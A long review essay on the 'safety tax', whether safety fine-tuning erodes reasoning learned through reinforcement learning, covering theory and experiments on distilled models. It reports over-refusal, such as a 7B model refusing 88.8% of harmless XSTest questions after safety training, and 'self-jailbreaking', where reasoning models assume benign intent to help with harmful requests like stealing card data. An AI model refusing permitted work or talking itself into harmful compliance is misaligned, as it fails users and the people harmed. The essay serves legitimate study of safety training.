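# Does safety fine-tuning erode abilities that a model learned through reinforcement learning?

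## Reinforcement learning and the safety training that follows it

Safety fine-tuning teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. Developers of models for difficult mathematics, science and programming usually do it after training the model to reason at length. Both rounds of training adjust the same weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's output, so safety fine-tuning can weaken the reasoning ability the model learned earlier. Researchers call the resulting drop in reasoning scores the "safety tax", and they disagree about how large it is and whether developers can avoid it.

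### Two ways of training a model

A base model has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large amount of text. Developers then train it further with two methods, which *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes by where the training text comes from. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce answers that people or other models have written. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn higher rewards more likely.

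*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with an arithmetic problem. A juggler has 16 balls, half of them are golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue. The task is to count the blue golf balls. Under SFT, the model receives the problem together with a worked solution (16 / 2 = 8 golf balls, 8 / 2 = 4 blue ones), and training raises the probability that the model assigns to each successive token of that solution. SFT minimises the average of −log π(y | x), where x is the problem, y is the supplied solution and π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to y given x. SFT gives no credit for an equally correct solution that is worded differently.

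Under RL the model receives only the problem. It writes several solutions, a program checks whether each one ends in 4, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The aim is to maximise the average reward r(x, y) over solutions y that the model produces. Most versions subtract a penalty equal to β times the KL divergence between the model and a reference copy of it. KL divergence measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

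*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used a variant that scores each attempt relative to the other attempts at the same question. The model makes 16 attempts, and each receives the score (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 are right and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question gives no reward signal.

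Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) can both teach a model to refuse. In SFT, the developer pairs a request, such as one for a plan to steal credit card details from a shop's customers, with a written refusal and trains the model to reproduce that refusal. In RL, the model writes several replies to the request, and a second model, called the reward model, scores them for safety. DeepSeek-AI trained its safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with replies labelled safe or unsafe. Text from the model being trained is called on-policy data, and text from people or other models is called off-policy data.

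The two lines of working in the juggler problem are a short chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. Reasoning models write far longer ones, sometimes tens of thousands of tokens. DeepSeek-AI produced this behaviour in a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a base model, with no worked examples of reasoning. During training, its accuracy on a high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "mistake", "check" and "however" became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait", which often marks a return to an earlier step, was almost absent at first and became common only after about 8,000 training steps. A later round of safety training might damage these habits of checking and backtracking.

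### The order of the stages and the reason for the last one

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, simplify the production of a reasoning model to two stages, reasoning training and then safety training. They start from a chat model that already follows instructions and refuses many harmful requests. Actual pipelines are more complicated. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1, the successor of R1-Zero, in four stages: SFT on a few thousand examples, RL on reasoning, SFT on a mixture of reasoning and other material, and a second round of RL. The last stage ran for 1,700 steps and included rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness only in the final 400, alongside continued rewards for correct mathematics and code. According to *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026), the safety stage in other pipelines is commonly SFT on safe chains of thought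 and safe answers, followed by RL with a safety reward. In this report, safety fine-tuning means SFT unless otherwise stated.

Developers add a safety stage partly because reasoning training often makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Huang and colleagues put 1,000 harmful questions to a 32-billion-parameter chat model and to a version of it trained in long reasoning. The chat model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the questions, and the reasoning version to 60.4%. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) reports the same pattern across several model families. On 313 harmful prompts, the original models complied less than 5% of the time and their reasoning versions 60–95% of the time, although the reasoning training had covered only harmless subjects such as mathematics and code.

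The chains of thought provide part of the explanation. Given the request about stolen card details, a model might assume, without any evidence in the request, that the user is a security professional testing a shop's defences, and then help. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. When asked to classify the same prompts, the models labelled 95–99% of them unsafe, so they could still recognise harm. In the one model that Yong and Bach retrained, including as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning in the training data raised the refusal rate above 95%.

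It is less clear that RL weakens refusals as SFT does. Yong and Bach report that some models trained by RL alone became compliant. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite. They compared six RL-trained models and two SFT-trained ones with their starting models on five sets of harmful prompts. The share of harmful answers rose by about 25 percentage points after SFT on reasoning text and fell by about 3 after RL.

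Results varied around that average. Two of the six RL models started from a mathematics model that already answered 63% of the prompts in the largest set harmfully. It had few refusals to lose, and its rate fell after RL. In the other four, the rate on that set rose by no more than 6 points. The fairest comparison is between models with the same 32-billion-parameter starting point, whose rate was 9.9%. RL raised it to 15.7%, while SFT raised it to 27.5% in one model and 50.3% in another. RL appears to do less harm here, but it also improved reasoning only modestly in these experiments, so a smaller side effect is not surprising.

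### RL-trained and distilled reasoning models

The term "reasoning model" covers two kinds of system. An RL-trained reasoning model was itself trained with RL on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek-R1 is an example, though its training also included SFT. A distilled reasoning model learned to produce long chains of thought through SFT on text written by another model, usually an RL-trained one. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is a distilled model, despite having "R1" in its name. DeepSeek-AI made it by training a Qwen model for two or three passes over 800,000 examples prepared for R1, and used no RL in that process.

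Most of the research uses distilled models because they are small and cheap to retrain. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, and training R1-Zero with RL took 512 specialised processors about 198 hours. The distilled versions have between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, and a university group can download one and retrain it in an afternoon. The 2025 experiment that gave the safety tax its name used models that had learned to reason through SFT.

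Such an experiment shows what happens when one round of imitation follows another. It is weaker evidence about abilities learned through RL, because a distilled model learned similar behaviour by copying it rather than through trial and reward. Abilities learned in these two ways may be equally exposed to later training, but a large loss of ability in a distilled model cannot show this without evidence from models trained with RL.

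### Measuring the tax

The safety tax is the drop in a reasoning score from just before safety fine-tuning to just after it, with any rise counted as zero:

safety tax = max(0, score before − score after)

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives this definition in general form, where the score is the model's average reward on harmless reasoning problems. In an example from *Beyond SFT* (2025), a reasoning model scored 49.24% on a set of hard science questions before safety training and 47.54% after SFT on a safety dataset, so the tax was 1.70 percentage points. When the safety training used RL instead, the model scored 49.68%, which is above its original score, so the tax was zero.

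On a test of 198 questions, a tax of 1.70 points is a loss of between three and four questions, which chance variation between runs could produce. The formula also overstates the average tax because it counts losses in full but counts gains as zero. If safety training had no effect, and scores rose by 2 points half the time and fell by 2 points the other half, the average tax would be 1 point. Small reported taxes therefore mean little without repeated runs and the raw scores.

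Most of the reasoning scores in this literature come from four benchmarks. AIME is a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and researchers usually use the 30 problems from a single year, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems of graded difficulty. GPQA contains doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology; the 198 questions above are its "Diamond" subset. LiveCodeBench tests programming with problems like those in algorithm contests. To reduce noise, DeepSeek-AI had its models answer each AIME and GPQA question 64 times and averaged the results, which many smaller studies lack the resources to do.

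Two further benchmarks measure safety behaviour. StrongREJECT is the set of 313 harmful prompts that Yong and Bach used, and a safe model should decline all of them. XSTest measures over-refusal, which is declining harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). It also includes some harmful questions for contrast. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) describes over-refusal as a frequent by-product of safety training. Over-refusal is a drawback for users, but the safety tax as defined here does not include it.

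### History: the alignment tax

The worry that safety training erodes abilities is older than reasoning models. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic discussed it under the name "alignment tax", meaning any loss of ability that comes from making a model helpful, honest and harmless. They tested a mild intervention on models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They placed 14 sample conversations with a polite and accurate assistant before each input, or trained the model to behave as though those conversations were there. On two programming tests, the conversations made small models noticeably worse and the two largest ones somewhat better. On a word-prediction test, models of every size did slightly worse.

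None of the sample conversations showed an assistant refusing a harmful request, so this was hardly safety fine-tuning in the present sense, and Askell and colleagues warned that stronger interventions might well reduce a model's abilities. Stronger interventions followed in 2022. OpenAI reported that InstructGPT, an early model trained by RL on human preferences, scored lower on several public language tests after this training, and that mixing in pretraining text reduced the losses. Later that year Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained models by RL to be both helpful and harmless. They found that the training markedly reduced the abilities of small models but had little or no such effect on larger ones.

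These results explain why many researchers came to see the tax as a problem of small models. They do not settle whether safety training erodes abilities learned through reinforcement learning, because the abilities studied in 2021 and 2022 came mostly from pretraining on vast amounts of text. Long reasoning comes from a much shorter stage near the end of training, and safety training directly follows it.

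### Inherent or avoidable

One view is that the training procedure itself causes the loss of ability, known as a "tax". Huang and colleagues conclude that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" between reasoning and safety when safety training follows reasoning training. Wang and colleagues go further by including in their definition of the tax that fine-tuning on safety data "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance.

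The opposing view is that the loss comes from poor methods and becomes negligible with better ones. *Beyond SFT* provides some evidence for this, since it found zero tax after safety training by RL. Sun and colleagues also use RL, mix reasoning problems into the safety training, and remove from each training step the part that would worsen reasoning. They report that this effectively eliminates the tax in models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Cho and colleagues also dispute that a trade-off is inevitable, but they measured how reasoning training affects safety, not how safety training affects reasoning. A model that keeps its refusals while learning mathematics might still lose some mathematical ability when it is later taught to refuse more.

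The two groups studied somewhat different procedures. Huang and colleagues finished reasoning training first, then used supervised fine-tuning on safety examples alone, and they limit their conclusion to this sequential training. Sun and colleagues keep rewarding correct reasoning during safety training. If their result holds, it refutes the claim that safety training always reduces reasoning ability, but a developer who fine-tunes a finished reasoning model on refusals could still see the full loss that Huang and colleagues reported.

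## What theory predicts when one kind of training follows another

Basic calculus shows when a step of safety training weakens reasoning. Researchers have also proved theorems about SFT after RL, and about training for safety and another task together. The theorems differ on whether a loss of ability is unavoidable, largely because their assumptions differ.

### Gradients that point in opposing directions

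Let θ stand for all of a model's weights and L(θ) for its loss on reasoning problems, where a lower loss is better. For a model trained by RL, L can be minus the average reward, so that a rise in loss is a fall in reward. The gradient g lists how fast L rises as each weight increases. For a small weight change Δθ,

L(θ + Δθ) ≈ L(θ) + ⟨g, Δθ⟩

The inner product ⟨g, Δθ⟩ multiplies each weight's entry in g by the change in that weight and adds up the results. A step of safety training moves the weights against the gradient s of the safety loss, so Δθ = −ηs, where η is the learning rate. The reasoning loss therefore changes by about −η⟨g, s⟩. If ⟨g, s⟩ is positive, the step improves both safety and reasoning. If it is negative, the two gradients oppose each other and the step damages reasoning.

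Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient of its reasoning loss is g = (2, 1), the gradient of its safety loss is s = (−1, 1), and the learning rate is η = 0.1. The safety step is then −ηs = (0.1, −0.1), which to first order raises the reasoning loss by 2 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. If s were (1, 1), the step would be (−0.1, −0.1) and the reasoning loss would fall by 0.3.

Sun and colleagues derive the same expression for SAVeR², their method for training on safety and reasoning together. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, apply it to SFT on safety data. Because benchmark scores are hard to differentiate, they estimate g from the loss on a small set of general examples. They caution that the calculation holds only near the current weights and only for the chosen examples. They consider conflicting gradients one of several causes of lost ability,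 along with the choice of data and badly calibrated refusals.

*Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) measures the conflict in a real model for each attention head, a component that passes information between tokens. The score is (1 − cos)/2, where cos is the cosine of the angle between the safety gradient and the gradient on general benchmark questions. It is 0 if the gradients point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are opposed. The score doesn't depend on the gradients' lengths, so it shows where a conflict lies but not how much a training step would reduce ability.

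### When the reasoning gradient is close to zero

If RL has converged, no small change to the weights raises the reward any further. The gradient g is then near zero, and the first-order term almost vanishes whatever the direction of the safety step. The next term in the expansion becomes the important one:

L(θ + Δθ) ≈ L(θ) + ⟨g, Δθ⟩ + ½ΔθᵀHΔθ

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. With suitably chosen axes, the second-order term is the sum of ½ × curvature × step² along each axis. No curvature is negative at a minimum of the loss, so to second order a safety step can only damage reasoning or leave it unchanged.

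Suppose the loss has curvature 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and the safety step moves the weights by 0.1 in each. The loss rises by ½ × 100 × 0.1² + ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.505. If the step avoids the high-curvature direction, the loss rises by only 0.005. Halving the step in both directions helps far less, leaving a rise of about 0.126.

Full convergence is an idealisation. Both terms matter if an RL run stops early. Even then, the gradient can vanish on individual questions, such as those the model answers correctly in every attempt, and a safety fine-tuning step can still damage those answers.

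Gradient projection, which removes the conflicting part of each safety step, is limited when g is near zero because g then gives little information about what to remove. For SAVeR², Sun and colleagues prove that the tax left after projection is at most K/2 times the sum of the squared lengths of all the steps, where K is an upper bound on the curvature. For 160 steps of length 0.01, the bound on the tax is 0.008 if K is 1 and 0.8 if K is 100. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a bound of 0.8 rules out very little.

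### Whether safety training reaches the steep directions

A model has billions of weights, so a random step would mostly miss a small number of steep directions. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) calculate the expected damage from a random step of length η as η²/(2n) times the sum of all the curvatures, where n is the number of weights. If a model had a million weights, with a curvature of 100 in 100 directions and no curvature elsewhere, a random step of length 0.1 would raise the loss by 0.00005 on average. A step of the same length along one of the steep directions would raise it by 0.5, or 10,000 times as much.

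Training steps are not random, however, and their direction changes as the weights move. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by about −ts + ½t²(∇s)s, where ∇s describes how the safety gradient changes from place to place. Even if the first term is at right angles to every steep direction, the second may not be. In that case, movement in the steep directions grows as t², and the damage grows as the square of that movement, or t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies this part of the damage by 16. A developer who finds no conflict at the first step therefore cannot assume that none will develop later.

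Springer and colleagues derived this result for the reverse problem, in which fine-tuning on harmless tasks erodes safety. They define a skill as any set of preferred answers, so their algebra also applies to reasoning. The result requires that the skill's curvature be concentrated in a few directions and that the new training bend towards them. Their measurements support the first condition for safe answers, but they did not test it for long reasoning.

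A developer who does not know where the steep directions lie could spread each step over many directions, though this would weaken the training signal. *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) gives the expected damage from a random step as (η²/2)·tr(HM), where M describes how the step is spread. In the worst case for where the curvature lies, the damage stays at its minimum only while the step keeps, on average, at most 1/√d of the original gradient, where d is the number of weights (one thousandth for a million weights). Above that share, the damage grows with the square of the share kept.

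SFT and RL may also move a model's weights in different directions. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of published models before and after each kind of training. RL left between 36% and 92% of the stored weights unchanged, and SFT between 0.6% and 19%. Rounding exaggerates this contrast, because the usual 16-bit number format discards very small changes. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in RL, most of the weights that had seemed unchanged did change.

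Their evidence about which weights change is more useful here. RL tended to avoid changing the "principal" weights, which are the largest in a simplified version of each weight matrix, while SFT rotated the matrices' main directions much more than RL did. Zhu and colleagues use principal weights as a stand-in for steep directions because measuring curvature directly takes too much computation for models with long chains of thought. In earlier experiments they cite, altering these weights sharply reduced reasoning performance.

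If SFT on refusals behaves the same way, it will disturb weights that reasoning depends on, while safety training by RL will leave them mostly unchanged. *Beyond SFT* reported no loss of reasoning ability after safety training by RL, which fits this prediction. But Zhu and colleagues examined SFT runs on mathematics, code and other reasoning subjects, and a short run on refusals may change the weights much less. They also measured where RL changes the weights, and did not test whether later SFT undoes those changes.

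### A theorem about SFT after RL

Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, study the order of training directly. They prove, under certain assumptions, that SFT lowers the reward that RL had reached:

average reward after SFT ≤ average reward after RL − aλ

Here a is the least amount by which SFT changes the model's answers, measured as the average KL divergence from the RL-trained model. The factor λ is the reward lost per unit of divergence. Both are positive, so the reward must fall.

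The setting has four main assumptions. The prompts for SFT and RL come from the same distribution, and rewards have a finite limit. SFT changes the answers by at least an amount a and at most a larger amount A. RL has reached a local maximum, and near it the reward falls at least in proportion to the divergence from that maximum.

Niu and colleagues do not give a numerical value for λ. If a is 0.05, the guaranteed drop is 0.1 when λ is 2 and 0.0001 when λ is 0.002. The theorem holds in both cases, but only the first drop would matter to a developer.

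The result depends mostly on the last assumption, which the proof asserts without deriving. At a local maximum, nearby models cannot earn more reward, but they may earn the same. In the juggler problem, SFT could teach the model to write "half of 16 is 8" in place of "16 / 2 = 8". The divergence would rise while the reward stayed the same, so λ would be zero for that change and the theorem would imply no drop in reward.

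The assumption does hold for the reward minus the KL penalty. Niu and colleagues quote the standard formula for the solution that maximises this total, and it implies that moving a divergence of k away from that solution lowers the total by exactly βk. But the total includes the penalty for departing from the reference model, which reasoning benchmarks don't measure. The penalty also keeps RL from reaching the highest possible reward, so later SFT on correct answers could in principle raise the reward.

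Niu and colleagues have a weaker result that does not need the maximum. If SFT changes the answers by an average divergence of at most B, it can raise the average reward by no more than R√(2B), where R is the largest possible reward. The inequality behind this result also limits any fall to the same amount. With rewards of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and B = 0.02, the average reward can change by at most 0.2, which is 10 percentage points of accuracy.

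The limit is much less informative for long reasoning, because divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer. An average divergence of 0.001 per token over 10,000 tokens gives B = 10 and limits the change in reward to about 4.5, but the reward cannot change by more than 2 anyway.

Their experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a 600-million-parameter model, and 10,657 English sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. They first trained the model by RL to judge the sentences, with a reward of +1 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one. They then applied SFT for two passes over data for the same task. The reward dropped sharply once SFT began and ended at about 0.343, below the original model's 0.385 before any RL. The final reward corresponds to an accuracy of about 67%, roughly two points below the original model's.

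The RL reward required a strict answer format, and SFT changed the format slightly, so scoring by that format could have marked correct labels wrong. Niu and colleagues therefore searched the whole output and accepted the last label in it. The drop they report is a loss of accuracy, but they measured it in a very small model on a task that needs no long chain of thought.

The theorem probably does not cover safety fine-tuning. Its first assumption fails because requests for help with fraud come from a different distribution than competition mathematics problems. The central step of the proof could still apply if refusal training changed the model's answers to mathematics problems by at least a, and if every such change lowered the reward. Both conditions are plausible for a model that uses the same weights for everything, but assuming them means assuming that refusal training makes the model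 worse at mathematics, which is the question at issue.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also contrasts the two methods, treating a language model as choosing among strategies for solving a problem. In this framework, RL strengthens every strategy that solves the training problems, while SFT, run to convergence, keeps only the strategies best supported by the demonstrations. SFT could therefore eliminate a valid strategy because the demonstrations did not include it.

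In the accompanying experiments, such forgetting varied among models trained on demonstrations from Qwen3-32B. A smaller Qwen model outscored the RL-trained models on GPQA Diamond, while a model from Google's Gemma family forgot much more. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* attributes the difference to how closely the demonstrations matched what each model would have written itself.

### Whether the two goals conflict

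A loss after sequential training does not prove that safety and reasoning are incompatible. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, consider a model trained on a task and on safety data at the same time, with a weight w on the safety part. They define the capability gap as the model's loss on the task minus the lowest loss achievable. At the best solution to the joint problem,

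capability gap ≤ w × Σ P(x) × KL(safety answers to x, task answers to x)

The sum covers only prompts x that appear in both datasets, so the gap is zero if they share none. P(x) is x's share of the safety data. Suppose 2% of the safety prompts are chemistry questions that also appear in the task data, where they are paired with answers instead of refusals, and the divergence between the two sets of responses is 3. With w = 0.5, the gap is at most 0.5 × 0.02 × 3 = 0.03.

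Chen and colleagues had in mind a developer who adds a capability to a model that is already safe. The formula describes the best joint solution, so it does not depend on which ability the model learned first. For reasoning and refusal, it implies that a model can in principle refuse every harmful request without getting worse at mathematics. A loss on mathematics would then come from the training procedure or the limits of the model. SFT on refusals alone could cause such a loss because it does not optimise the joint objective.

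If training keeps the weights within a distance ε of the starting model, the loss on the earlier skill rises by at most ε times a constant that bounds how steeply that loss can change nearby. By the same reasoning, limiting the distance would protect mathematical ability during safety training, but a small ε also restricts what the model can learn about safety.

To test the theory, Chen and colleagues first trained Llama-2-7B on Orca, a general set of instructions answered by GPT-4, which stood in for safety data. They then trained it on other datasets while penalising any loss on Orca. The capability gap was smallest for a dataset of code changes, whose prompts have little in common with Orca's, and larger for Alpaca, another general instruction set. These results agree with the formula, but they did not train the model on refusals or test long reasoning.

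The result of zero also assumes that a single set of weights can produce the ideal answers to both kinds of prompt. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation*, give a reason why a real model may not be able to do this. A model represents far more features (such as topics, tones or grammatical roles) than it has dimensions, so it assigns them directions that are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles. When the model reads one feature, it also picks up a little of every other active feature, in proportion to the overlap between their directions.

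In varied pretraining text, any two features are rarely active together, so training keeps their overlap small. Narrow fine-tuning data repeatedly activate the same few features, and training can then merge their directions. If one feature is active with strength 2 and its overlap with another grows from 0.02 to 0.3, the error in reading the other grows from 0.04 to 0.6. The output changes only when the error is large enough for a different token to score highest. Under this theory, keeping gradients at right angles gives only partial protection, because the model has more features than independent directions. Chen, Zhu and Wang developed the theory for abilities learned in pretraining, so applying it to abilities learned through RL is an extrapolation.

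### From directions to amounts

Predicting a safety tax in points would require knowing the curvature of a real model, but the matrix H has about 49 quintillion entries for a model with 7 billion weights. Springer and colleagues approximate a related matrix by using 100 safe answers and compressing each block of weights to 4,096 random combinations. They then calculate an overlap score that measures how far fine-tuning moved the weights in the directions to which safety is most sensitive.

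Tests of the score covered two models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, and seven fine-tuning datasets. When all the weights were trained, the score generally separated the datasets that made the models more harmful from the benign ones, with one exception. With LoRA, which trains only a small addition to frozen weights, the score had no clear relationship to harmfulness. Even where the score worked, it ranked datasets by risk but did not predict the size of the loss.

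The theory shows that safety fine-tuning can reduce a reasoning ability learned through RL, and that the harm comes from steps that oppose the reasoning gradient or move in directions where reasoning loss rises steeply. It can't predict whether a model will lose half a point or thirty, because the constants needed to calculate this aren't known for any large reasoning model. The size of the loss has to be measured by testing models before and after safety training.

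## Experiments on distilled reasoning models

Estimates of the safety tax from experiments on distilled reasoning models range from zero to about 31 percentage points. Four papers reporting such experiments appeared between February and April 2025 and used overlapping models and benchmarks. *Safety Tax* reported severe losses, while the other three reported small losses or none.

### Large losses in three 32-billion-parameter models

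Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three finished reasoning models with 32 billion parameters each: s1.1-32B, LIMO-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They updated all the weights of each model using 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses, making five passes over the data at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. For s1.1-32B, this took 10 to 15 minutes on eight H200 GPUs.

The researchers compared two sets of responses. They built the first, DirectRefusal, in which every chain of thought is the sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a brief refusal. The second is a sample from SafeChain, a dataset whose chains of thought run to several paragraphs. For example, the SafeChain response to a request for classified details of FBI investigations discusses why someone might ask, the relevant law and the harm a leak could do before refusing.

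The table gives the results for s1.1-32B in percent. The first row shows the Qwen chat model that s1.1-32B was made from, before any reasoning training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |
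| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but the average reasoning score fell by 30.91 points. Reasoning training had added only 22.64 points, so the model ended up worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from. The two models differ by only one problem on AIME, but the gap on MATH-500 is far too large to be chance. The model solved 244 MATH-500 problems after DirectRefusal, compared with 458 before it and 326 for the chat model.

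The chat model solves problems with a short chain of thought. After training on a one-sentence chain of thought 5,000 times, it may have stopped writing out even those few steps. Accuracy scores alone cannot show whether this happened or whether the model also lost mathematical knowledge.

SafeChain reduced the average by 7.09 points and cut harmful answers by about half. For the other two models, Huang and colleagues report only GPQA scores. DirectRefusal lowered the DeepSeek model's score from 55.56% to 40.40% and LIMO-32B's from 49.49% to 34.85%. SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's score to 41.41%, but the DeepSeek model's only to 54.55%, a loss of two questions out of 198.

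The DeepSeek model also gained little safety from SafeChain, with harmful answers falling from 50.7% to 42.1%. In LIMO-32B, harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%, and the model answered 16 fewer GPQA questions correctly. Huang and colleagues describe their results as a trade-off between reasoning and safety, but that description does not fit LIMO-32B well, because it reasoned worse without becoming safer.

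### Reports of little or no loss

*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had reached a different conclusion a month earlier. Jiang and colleagues took 50,000 requests, split equally among four categories: plainly harmful, plainly harmless, harmful but disguised as harmless, and harmless but worded to look harmful. A 70-billion-parameter distilled model from DeepSeek wrote five responses to each request, and Llama-Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, checked them. Jiang and colleagues kept the requests for which all five responses were safe and picked one response at random for each, which left 40,000 examples.

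About 55% of these examples are harmless requests with helpful answers. The sample Huang and colleagues used contained only plainly worded harmful requests, so the two experiments used quite different data under the same name.

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek's distilled 7B and 8B models for two epochs at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵. In the 7B model, MATH-500 rose from 83.4% to 83.6% and LiveCodeBench from 39.3% to 39.6%, while AIME fell from 40.0% to 33.3%, or two fewer problems solved. In the 8B model, MATH-500 fell by 3.4 points, LiveCodeBench barely changed, and AIME rose from 16.7% to 43.3%. The share of safe responses on StrongREJECT rose modestly, from 36.4% to 53.4% in the 7B model and from 46.6% to 62.3% in the 8B model.

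In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) aimed for stronger safety with far fewer examples. They gathered about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates to leave 41,000. For each request, they gave DeepSeek-R1 a written policy on the relevant kind of harm and had it reason about the policy before answering. GPT-4o then graded each result for safety, use of the relevant rules and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 examples received full marks on all three. The team kept 1,000 of these, chosen to cover different kinds of harm and different sources.

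They fine-tuned five DeepSeek distilled models on these examples for five passes at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, which amounts to 40 training steps. The average share of safe responses across four safety tests rose from 54% to 94%. The average over five benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge changed as follows:

| Model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 44.2 | 43.0 | −1.2 |
| 7B | 60.4 | 57.4 | −3.0 |
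| 8B | 56.3 | 55.2 | −1.1 |
| 14B | 70.2 | 68.8 | −1.4 |
| 32B | 74.8 | 76.1 | +1.3 |

The mean loss is 1.1 points, or 1.3 if the 32B model's gain is counted as zero. Changes on individual benchmarks were larger. The 7B model lost 6.7 points on AIME, 4.6 on GPQA and 5.5 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose by half a point, which raised its average. The 32B model solved two fewer AIME problems but gained 5.0 points on GPQA and 7.4 on HumanEval. Wang and colleagues took one answer per question, so some of these gains and losses are probably noise.

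In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) claim to make models safer "without compromising reasoning capability". They collected 10,000 plain harmful requests and 5,000 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. They instructed DeepSeek-R1 to look for risks while reasoning about each prompt and to refuse if it found obvious ones. They kept only the refusals and trained distilled models of five sizes on them for one pass, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the rate in *Safety Tax*.

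Their averages support the title at most sizes. The 32B model, for example, went from 69.65 to 70.32. However, one of the five benchmarks is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions and has little to do with long reasoning. Scores on it rose by 3 to 8 points at every size. Without TruthfulQA, the 32B model's average fell from 70.98 to 69.92. The averages of the 1.5B, 7B and 8B models also fell, by 0.8 to 1.9 points, and only the 14B model's average rose, by 1.2 points.

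LiveCodeBench scores fell at all five model sizes, by 0.6 to 3.6 points. The smallest drop is one problem out of 166 and is not meaningful on its own. If rises and falls were equally likely and independent, all five scores would fall about once in 32 times. The results are not fully independent because the models answered the same problems, but a small loss in programming ability seems more likely than none.

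The larger side effect was over-refusal. The 7B model refused 8.4% of the harmless questions in XSTest before safety training and 88.8% after. The 32B model's refusal rate rose from 4.8% to 18.8%, and one of the questions it refused was "How do I best execute a risky plan?" Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the lack of harmless requests in their data. The 7B model's safety tax is small, since it lost only about one point in reasoning, but the model would be of little use to anyone whose questions sounded slightly dangerous.

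### Retests by other groups

SafeChain appears to harm reasoning more when other groups test it. Zhang and colleagues sampled several answers per question from the 8B SafeChain model and found that its AIME score fell from 50.57% to 40.48%. Jiang and colleagues, who used a single answer per problem, had reported a rise of 27 points. Zhang and colleagues found only small changes on the other reasoning benchmarks. MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench each fell by 1.2 points, and GPQA rose by 1.7.

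Wang and colleagues trained their own versions on all 40,000 SafeChain examples. The 1.5B model lost 4.2 points on average and the 7B model lost 0.7. They measured the original 7B model at 73.8% on HumanEval, whereas Jiang and colleagues measured 39.0%, so the apparent 24-point gain after SafeChain training probably reflects an unusually low starting score. Jiang and colleagues discouraged repeated text in their programming tests, which may have interfered with the original model's code.

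Sun and colleagues made the widest comparison, testing existing safety methods and their own on distilled models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They measured reasoning by averaging scores on AIME, MATH-500, LiveCodeBench, HumanEval and the knowledge test MMLU. Before safety training, the 7B model averaged 65.50 and the 14B model 73.35.

Most of the existing methods in this comparison use RL for the safety stage. PPO and GRPO (the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1) are general-purpose RL algorithms, used here with a single reward for safe responses. TARS and Alpha-Align are RL methods designed for safety. STAR-1 uses SFT, as does an entry labelled "SFT", which is probably the short training on 100 examples that precedes the RL stage of SAVeR².

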